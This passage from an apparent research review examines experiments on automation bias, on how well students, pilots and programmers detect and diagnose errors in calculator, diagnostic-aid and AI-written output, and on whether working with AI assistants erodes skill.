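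Reichenbach and colleagues also examined how the 11 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had checked every one, and the readings contradicted the aid. Four of these five appear to have looked at the readings without taking them in, much as Bainbridge warned that operators could copy down numbers without noticing them. A person can also understand the contrary evidence and still side with the aid.

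This matters for anyone who wants proof that an engineer has checked something. A log can record that a reviewer opened a calculation and the corresponding drawings, but not that the reviewer compared them.

### Whether expertise protects people

Most participants in the experiments above were students with a few hours of training or ordinary school arithmetic. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed a wider range of studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

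The Berlin experiments are consistent with this, because training reduced these errors but did not prevent them. Students who had seen the aid fail did much better, but even in the most successful group, 2 of the 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. The review found only that experts are not immune, so they may still do better than beginners.

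Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention. That is more typical of a cockpit or control room than of a desk where an engineer is reading one calculation. But people can miss errors even without competing tasks. The students with the faulty calculator had only one task and as much time as they wanted, and most still accepted the answer of 60.

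Some of the evidence on experts comes from pilots. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wing or the tail. One group had an aid that identified where the ice was, and another group's aid also recommended what to do. Both aids helped pilots make more correct decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, mostly because they followed the aid even though the motion they felt in the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended a response did more harm.

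The evidence is mixed on whether engineers would check more carefully, as that last result might suggest, if tools gave them information and left the decision to them. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids in an experiment with 56 engineering students. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out the actions once the student agreed. The students showed complacency and automation bias with all three, regardless of how much the aid did.

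### What airline pilots still noticed without automation

Experts may also lose some of the knowledge they need for checking. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a full flight simulator at NASA with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

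The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When arriving at the airport without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and from the assigned speed on 7. With the autopilot on, they strayed from the assigned speed on 4. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of these aids off, so they had kept the skill with little practice.

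The 16 pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight without their usual navigation computer. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a radio beacon. But 7 misplaced the point where a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, and 6 then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

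The part of the experiment most like checking an engineering result involved faulty instruments. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns the crew of such failures. They then made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude, and later made the heading indicator point the wrong way. Other cockpit instruments still gave the correct readings. Finally, they blocked the airspeed sensors, so every airspeed reading was wrong.

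| Failure | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who cross-checked | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 instrument failures, although the paper's summary lists recognising such failures among the skills they had problems with. They correctly diagnosed 37, and had particular trouble diagnosing failures of the heading indicator. All five pilots who did not compare the faulty altimeter with another one strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who did.

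Some correct diagnoses came too late. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot followed them until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two such warnings, while the rest got between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have practised only a few familiar failures, which would fit the Berlin finding that practice with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses.

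For an engineer, checking a result is more like the pilots' navigation and diagnosis than their steering. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, pilots who had not flown for four months kept their physical skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations. If the same is true of engineers, an engineer who can still operate design software fluently may have lost much of the knowledge needed to question its output.

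The 2014 experiment is weaker evidence that automation caused the pilots' problems, because it had no earlier test results for them and no comparison group who had flown without automation. All 16 pilots remembered thorough training in radio navigation and none still practised it, so they had probably lost some skill, but how much is unknown. About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They may have lost the skill because they stopped following what the automation did, or they may have been less attentive to begin with.

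### Knowledge, expectation and explanation

The calculator experiments compared people with different amounts of knowledge, none of whom had been given a reason to expect an error. Reichenbach and colleagues compared people with the same training but different experiences of the aid. Both knowledge and expectation made a difference. Among people who expect nothing to go wrong, knowledge improves detection somewhat, but detection remains low. People who have seen the tool fail are much more likely to use what they know.

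The pilots appear to be an exception, because they noticed almost every failure without a warning. But airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and these pilots probably expected the researchers to introduce failures. They were also watching instruments they had read for thousands of hours. An engineer who receives dozens of routine calculations a week has less reason to be alert.

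These results count against the claim that a knowledgeable checker will catch errors. They are weaker evidence on whether a checker needs knowledge at all, because none of the experiments included a group that completely lacked the relevant knowledge. Even a student with poor arithmetic could see that a 114-year-old grandmother was unlikely. Students' difficulty with the −5.25² problem is better evidence that checkers need knowledge, because students who did not know the rule had no way to see that their answer was wrong.

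None of the tools explained its answers as an AI tool can, by writing out each step of a calculation and answering questions about it. The calculator showed a number, and the diagnostic aid named a fault and sometimes listed what to do about it. Seeing the steps might make an error easier to find. A student who accepted 60 as the difference between two years might have questioned a line of working that gave 4 minus 2 as 0. But plausible working could also remove doubts that a number alone would have raised, particularly if the mistake is in an assumption and every later step is correct.

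The calculator repeated the same error each time a student retyped the problem, so retyping could only make a wrong answer look more certain. An AI model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, in which case the engineer knows that at least one is wrong. But it may also repeat a wrong answer and give reasons for it.

Most engineers who use AI tools have already seen them make mistakes, so they are in some ways closer to the students who had watched the diagnostic aid fail than to the students with the calculator. How much this protects them may depend on which mistakes they have seen. An engineer who has caught an AI tool inventing a reference might check every reference from then on but still accept its value for the wind load without checking it.

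## Experiments on spotting errors in AI-written solutions and code

Unlike the faulty calculator, a language model writes out its reasoning as well as its answer. Two early experiments on people using such models had discouraging results. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that people who programmed with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In 2024, Kabir and colleagues studied ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports that more than half of those answers were wrong, and that participants overlooked the errors in nearly 40 percent of cases. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because they were clear and sounded professional.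 Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### Engineering students judging GPT-5.1

Deutsch and Oca of Duke University ran an experiment with engineering students and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They first gave the model screenshots of 20 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics and 26 on electricity and magnetism, and asked each question 100 times. It chose the right answer 76 percent of the time in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

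The researchers then showed four of the model's solutions to 38 students who had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. Each solution consisted of a chosen answer and a short rationale. The students said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were. In the survey, the researchers told them not to use AI.

| Solution | Was it right? | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
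|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | No | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Yes | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | No | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Yes | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected 70 of the 76 wrong solutions, a hit rate of 92 percent. They accepted 60 of the 76 right ones and rejected the other 16, a false-alarm rate of 21 percent. They were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Deutsch and Oca report this correctly in their discussion section but state the opposite in their results section. They also conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions, which is harsh given the 92 percent hit rate.

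Students who used AI more tended to make fewer correct judgements. The rank correlation was −0.364 (p = .025), where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that heavier users always did worse. Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations, their term for the model's confident wrong answers. But they calculated it from all four judgements, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes came from rejecting correct solutions. Heavy users may therefore have been too suspicious of AI rather than too trusting, and the published figures don't show which. The correlation also can't show that using AI made anyone a worse judge, since students who find the subject hard may use AI more. Students who were more confident that they could detect hallucinations also tended to do worse, but that correlation was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (−0.301, p = .066).

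These students caught far more errors than the students with the calculator, but they had been asked to look for errors. Half of the solutions were wrong, and a student who could answer the question only had to compare two letters. Every participant had studied mechanics or electromagnetism, so the survey does not measure how many errors untrained people would catch. Deutsch and Oca planned to examine the effect of coursework, but they report correlations only for AI use and confidence.

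Some of the false alarms may have come from a general distrust of AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security weaknesses. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI model the other, although AI had written both. Most participants ignored the labels, but those who switched tended to choose the patch labelled as human-written, and some admitted that the label was why. The experiment recorded which patch people preferred, so it does not show whether they could tell a good patch from a bad one.

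### The same error rates at work

In the Duke survey, 81 percent of the students' rejections were justified (70 of 86). That share depends heavily on how many of the solutions are wrong. Suppose an engineer has the students' hit rate and false-alarm rate but uses a tool that gets only 1 solution in 100 wrong. Among 10,000 solutions:

- 100 are wrong, and the engineer flags 92 of them.
- 9,900 are right, and the engineer flags 2,079 of them.

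92 ÷ (92 + 2,079) ≈ 4%

Only about 4 percent of the flagged solutions are wrong. If 1 solution in 10 were wrong, about 33 percent of the flagged ones would be wrong.

The engineer's judgement still helps. Only 8 of the 7,829 solutions that the engineer accepts are wrong, or about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. But to get this benefit, somebody has to recheck the 2,171 flagged solutions to find the 92 that contain an error. Catching every error would raise the share of justified flags only from 4 to 5 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 21 to 2 percent would raise it to 32 percent.

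Diagnosis therefore matters even when the only decision is whether to accept a solution. To tell a real error from a false alarm, an engineer who senses a problem but cannot point to the faulty step has to redo the work or ask someone else. The example also assumes that the engineer would still catch 92 percent of errors when they are rare, which is optimistic because people tend to miss a larger share of rare errors.

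### A mistake that students also made

*VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes a power engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find, explain and correct the errors in a ChatGPT solution as part of an exam. The 2023 class worked on a solution by GPT-4, and the 2025 class on one by o1, a later model that reasons at length before answering.

In the 2025 problem, a source supplied a load that used 50 watts. The source and load also exchanged reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, in amounts that varied from −36 to +60 units. Students had to choose an inductor, a capacitor and a rule for switching the capacitor on to minimize the largest amount of reactive power at the source.

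ChatGPT chose components that cancelled the reactive power at the two ends of the range, which left up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. A better design cancels it at −12 and +36, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, and never leaves more than 24 units. ChatGPT's arithmetic mostly followed correctly from its poor choice, so a student who checked only the arithmetic would have found few errors.

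ChatGPT also stated that no better design was possible. A student could have disproved this with one trial calculation. For example, cancelling the reactive power at −30 instead of −36 lowers the worst case from 48 units to 45. But the student would have had to doubt the claim and know which quantity to recalculate.

| | 2023 class, GPT-4 solution | 2025 class, o1 solution |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the solution | nearly a dozen | 3 |
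| Students who found all or nearly all of them | 21 of 28 | 11 of 30 |
| Students who gave a fully correct solution | 10 of 28 | 8 of 30 |

Seven of the 30 students in 2025 found none of the errors. Many of GPT-4's errors had been much more obvious, such as giving one value as 4,167 ohms when the correct magnitude was about 4.2. The two classes had different students and somewhat different problems, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Still, about the same share of each class could solve the problem, while the share that found the errors fell by half. Students apparently could spot GPT-4's cruder errors without being able to solve the problem, but o1's main error was hard to see without knowing how to find the best design.

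In 2025, one student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was then unsure how to proceed. Advocates of independent checking recommend solving the problem first, but this exposes an error only if the person checking does not make the same one. Talkington and Molzahn suggest that the logical errors of recent models may often resemble those of students. If so, an engineer with shallow knowledge of the subject may agree with the tool most readily when both are wrong.

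### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

Researchers have proposed that programmers could check AI-written code by reading assertions instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it is not. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell if an assertion is correct. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an assertion about its result written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Half of the assertions were wrong.

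The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but flagged only 49 percent of the wrong ones. Their false-alarm rate of 26 percent was not much higher than the Duke students', but their hit rate was far lower. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

One function took two lists and returned the items they had in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it looked reasonable but failed when the first list contained a repeated item. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion flagged it. They had to think of an input that would expose the error, while a Duke student had only one answer to check, which may explain much of the difference in hit rates.

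Kaufman and colleagues also asked 10 other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example on which it failed (18 of 29 cases). In most of those cases, they already suspected that the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong.

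Some of the assertions in the main experiment came with a comment describing them in ordinary English, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgements. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when there was no comment, yet their average confidence was higher, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), an experiment with 173 programmers, found that comments influenced how much AI-written code they adopted, whatever their level of expertise, but it did not measure whether they noticed errors in the code.

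### Novices, experts and people with no training

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged the assertions better than inexperienced ones, though foundational skill might be expected to help people find errors. Neither programming experience, skill in Python nor practice at writing assertions predicted how often people were right. But everyone in the experiment could read Python, and most had between one and ten years of experience. The result suggests that a few more years of practice make little difference to this task, but it does not show how someone who had never learned to program would have done.

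Other comparisons of experts and novices have produced conflicting results. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier research on how people of different skill levels program with AI. Some researchers found that prior experience helped significantly, some found no significant effect, and others found that AI made experts perform worse. Experts did inspect data more closely and check more assumptions than novices. Most of this research measured how well people completed a task with AI, which depends on much more than whether they noticed its errors.

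Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied 10 marketing and sales professionals who lacked the relevant training and had never worked in programming or data science. An AI model, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales, and the participants read a plain-English description of its methods and results. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

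Participants caught no flaw consistently, and every participant missed some of the serious ones. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, and 5 of the 10 participants noticed. Participants also raised mistaken objections. One participant wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

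Lack of technical knowledge cannot explain all of this. Another analysis looked for the causes of sudden peaks in sales but ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, although they worked in marketing or sales and presumably knew that holidays affect sales. Presentation also mattered. In Virk and Liu's second survey, with 18 new participants, 8 of the 9 people who saw the AI's method set out step by step noticed the problem with the price, compared with 4 of the 9 who also saw alternative methods for each step. The surveys had no comparison group of data analysts, so they cannot show how many more flaws a trained person would have found.

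A person who lacks the knowledge to judge a solution can still refuse to accept it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) observed this among 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay. The trainees first tried to calculate the electric field around a charged rod, and 8 succeeded at least partly. Each then asked an AI tool for a solution and read it once. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted theirs straight away.

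| Trainee's own attempt | Leaned towards accepting, but wanted to check something | Did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem at least partly (8) | 6 | 2 |
| Did not solve it (12) | 10 | 2 |

The two groups gave similar verdicts for different reasons. Trainees who had solved the problem checked signs, units and assumptions, or compared the solution with their own. The others mostly could not follow the integration, and one wrote of these steps, "I do not know whether they are correct." Such a trainee avoids accepting a wrong solution but cannot confirm a correct one, and on a real project would have to ask someone else to check nearly everything.

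### Finding the cause of an error

Diagnosis is much harder to score than detection because researchers have to judge explanations instead of counting yes-or-no answers. Talkington and Molzahn asked their students to explain ChatGPT's errors but did not publish separate results for the explanations. Their figures do show that students can correct a solution without diagnosing it. In 2025, seven students found no errors but only two made no corrections, so at least five corrected something without identifying an error, perhaps by solving the problem from scratch.

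A student can also reject a solution for a bad reason. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), groups of students, mostly future engineers, assessed a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem that asked for a graph of the height of a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The model had skipped the numerical calculation needed to draw the graph accurately. Fifteen groups had prepared by solving a related problem, most of them correctly. Many of these groups still gave the AI solution high marks because it looked polished. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their own misconceptions about physics.

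Programming experiments more often measure repair. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 beginners who asked GPT-4o mini to write short C programs. Their software ran hidden tests on each program. If the program passed, the software usually added a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice, before showing the program to the student. Students then saw which test had failed, so they did not have to detect the error.

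Many students responded to their first faulty program by editing the code themselves. They got it working before asking the AI again in 92 percent of cases when the researchers' software had added the bug, and in 63 percent when the model had produced it. The added bugs were easier to fix because the rest of the program was already correct. The median repair changed 4 characters, compared with 24 for the model's own bugs. These beginners could often repair a program once they knew it had failed a test. But a student can make a test pass by trial and error, so the figures do not measure how many understood the cause.

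For *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers nine faulty programs and software that could prove whether a repaired program met its specification. Ten could ask GPT-4o mini for help and 15 worked without AI. People had written the faulty programs, so the experiment tested whether AI helps with diagnosis, not whether programmers can diagnose AI's mistakes.

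The group without AI repaired more programs. Programmers with less than five years of experience did better with AI, while more experienced ones did better without it. The novices sent the model an average of 25 requests, compared with about 5 for experienced programmers. When the model misidentified a bug, some participants got stuck trying one plausible repair after another without understanding why each failed. The groups were small, so these differences may not replicate in a larger experiment.

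*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers, who said they found most bugs easy to identify, especially when their code editor checked code as they worked. They said they had more trouble when the AI had misunderstood the request, made an assumption without confirming it or overlooked an unusual case. A person has to know what the program is for to recognise these faults.

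None of these experiments gave novices and experts the same faulty AI-written work and scored their explanations of what had gone wrong. That comparison would come closest to showing whether diagnosis requires foundational skill. Detection results cannot replace it, because the sceptical physics students gave the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

### Working on AI-assisted code later

Developers often have to diagnose faults in code that someone else accepted, and they will have more trouble if AI-assisted code is harder to understand. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested part of this concern in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. Then 75 other developers each extended one of the resulting programs without AI.

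The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), nor was any difference in the quality of the finished code. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code, so the result is consistent with a moderate advantage or a smaller disadvantage.

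These results count against the idea that AI assistance makes code drastically harder for others to work on. But the researchers asked developers to add features and did not test whether they could find hidden faults. The experiment also ran in late 2024, before developers commonly used agents that write large amounts of code on their own. A developer who accepts short suggestions one at a time probably understands the result better than one who receives a finished program.

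### Newer models make different errors

Newer models have replaced all those tested in these experiments, including GPT-5.1, and some of the errors have already disappeared. OpenAI's o3, released at the end of the 2025 Georgia Tech course, solved both the 2023 and 2025 power factor problems essentially correctly but still struggled with another problem from the course.

The results about people may stay valid longer than the results about models, but they also depend on the kind of error. Students who catch most of GPT-4's mistakes may catch a smaller share of a newer model's if those are subtler. Newer models still give wrong answers that look finished. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up many roofs and bridges. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed a problem, it typically stopped reasoning well before reaching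 its output limit and gave a complete but incorrect answer.

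## Experiments on whether working with AI prevents or erodes skill

The experiments described so far tested people on knowledge they already had. Working with AI every day may also keep an engineer from gaining knowledge or cause them to lose it. To study this, researchers ask people to work with AI for a while and then test them without it.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

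Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library that lets a Python program do several things at once. All of them had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and the researchers decided at random who could. The experiment went as follows:

1. Everyone wrote a short warm-up program in Python without AI.
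2. Everyone then had up to 35 minutes to write two programs with Trio. The first printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the second fetched records and dealt with missing ones. Both groups had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution.
3. Everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code did and answer questions about concepts, but they did not have to write any code.

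The researchers had told participants that a quiz would follow, but also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d; p = .010). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77 percent of the people without AI did better than the average person with it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the one above, since 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percent, but both figures show the AI group doing worse.

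The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .391). Everyone with AI completed both programs, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. The group without AI still did better on the quiz, even though some of its members had finished less of the work the quiz covered.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are the part of the quiz closest to detecting and diagnosing failures, and smallest on the code-reading questions. But Shen and Tamkin had not included this comparison in the plan they registered before the experiment, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

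### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
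| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed all the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. These scores don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also very small, and replacing one participant could have changed the 86 percent figure a lot. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that these habits caused the differences in scores.

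### Why fixing errors may teach debugging

The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, from which participants learned little, and others came from misunderstanding Trio.

For example, a programmer who wants a Trio program to pause for a second has to write "await" before the instruction. Without it, the program skips the pause, and Python warns that the instruction was never awaited. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to find out what "await" does, which the quiz tested. A participant who pasted in the AI's code already had "await" in the right place, so they had no reason to wonder why it was there.

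Running into errors does not seem to be enough, though. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores. The seven who asked only about concepts also made many errors, but they fixed them on their own and scored far higher. Time spent typing does not explain the difference either, because people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that operators come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens.

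The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors participants encountered. A researcher could test it by giving one group AI-written code that already works and another group the same code with faults to repair.

### How far the result applies

The participants already knew how to program, and more than half had at least seven years of experience. The experiment therefore shows how well people add a new skill to existing ones, but not what happens when someone learns programming itself with AI. A beginner might learn even less, because they would understand less of what the AI wrote, or might benefit more from its explanations.

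Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so the experiment could not measure whether the gap would grow or close over months of using Trio. They also received a flat $150 and had no job that required them to know the library, so they had less reason to understand their code than a programmer who expects to maintain it.

A newer model would probably not have changed the result much, since GPT-4o could already write both programs correctly. The comparison group matters more to the result. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster (d = 1.11) and did even worse on the quiz (d = 1.7). Several people without AI got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

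The researchers also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. About a quarter still did in the second pilot, despite stricter instructions. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Studies without such checks may be comparing AI users with other AI users, which would make any effect look smaller.

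### Agents that edit the code directly

Many programmers now use agents, which edit files directly, instead of chat assistants. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because people would have even less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variation of tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

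The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

Students who used the agent built better pages but understood them much less well (d > 0.80). They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from a better page. Among students whose first pages worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse.

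The students also took a quiz on web programming at the start. Chatbot users who knew more built better pages. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the page, but it still predicted how well they understood their code. A manager who looked only at the finished pages could not have told which agent users knew web programming.

The gap somewhat overstates the problem for oversight. Some questions were only about whether the student's code contained a particular function, which any engineer could look up. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type closest to diagnosis, which was about how the page would change if somebody altered a piece of the code.

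Agent users also said that they understood their code less well than chatbot users did. These students noticed gaps in their own understanding, at least in general terms, which Spinellis worries reviewers will not do. Most still preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Giving up when the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants solved problems with help from GPT-5, which the researchers had given the answers, so participants only had to ask for them. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. The other participants worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on how many they got right.

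| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% | 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% | 7% (d = 0.10) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% | 1% (d = 0.42) |

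The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they gave everyone a short test before the AI was available and excluded people based on their results. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

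Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the extra skips equaled about half the gap in problems solved. Some of the lower scores may reflect less willingness to try, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = .239). Engineers also need persistence to trace an odd result to its cause, but an engineer who has to sign a drawing may have strong reasons to keep going, while these participants lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem.

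In the second experiment, the 189 people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 82 who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, which makes it less likely that those who asked for hints were simply better at fractions, though they may have been more motivated.

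### Making help more expensive

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), researchers influenced how much help people used by deducting points for each request. The 124 participants solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and reduced the score by 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

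People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, an average of 6.67 times compared with 3.33. Everyone tended to get faster with practice, but people with cheap help improved least:

| Access to help | Increase in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

This is what one would expect if help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help, calculated from the test statistic, was about 0.28 standard deviations and significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < .10). At the end, the three groups placed equally many objects correctly, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to detect.

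The researchers also found that, after accounting for initial ability, people improved more if they spent more of the 20 minutes working before asking for help. The number of requests made no detectable difference. An engineer might therefore be able to use AI often and still learn, as long as they try each problem first. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to try first, and the "AI" could only reveal an object's position, not explain why it belonged there.

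### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it, and let some of them use AI. All the students then immediately took a test without AI. Those in the group without AI access answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations, p = .021). A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations, p = .068).

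More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which could account for about a fifth of the group's advantage. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so rule-breaking can't explain that result, but it is statistically less certain.

Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 other experiments and also found an average gain, of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). It would therefore be wrong to say that AI generally prevents people from learning.

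The results for programming are less favourable. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies in which 1,069 students learned to program with or without AI. It measured the effects with Hedges' g, which is almost the same as Cohen's d.

| Exam rules | Effect of AI on exam scores (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
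|---|---|---|
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
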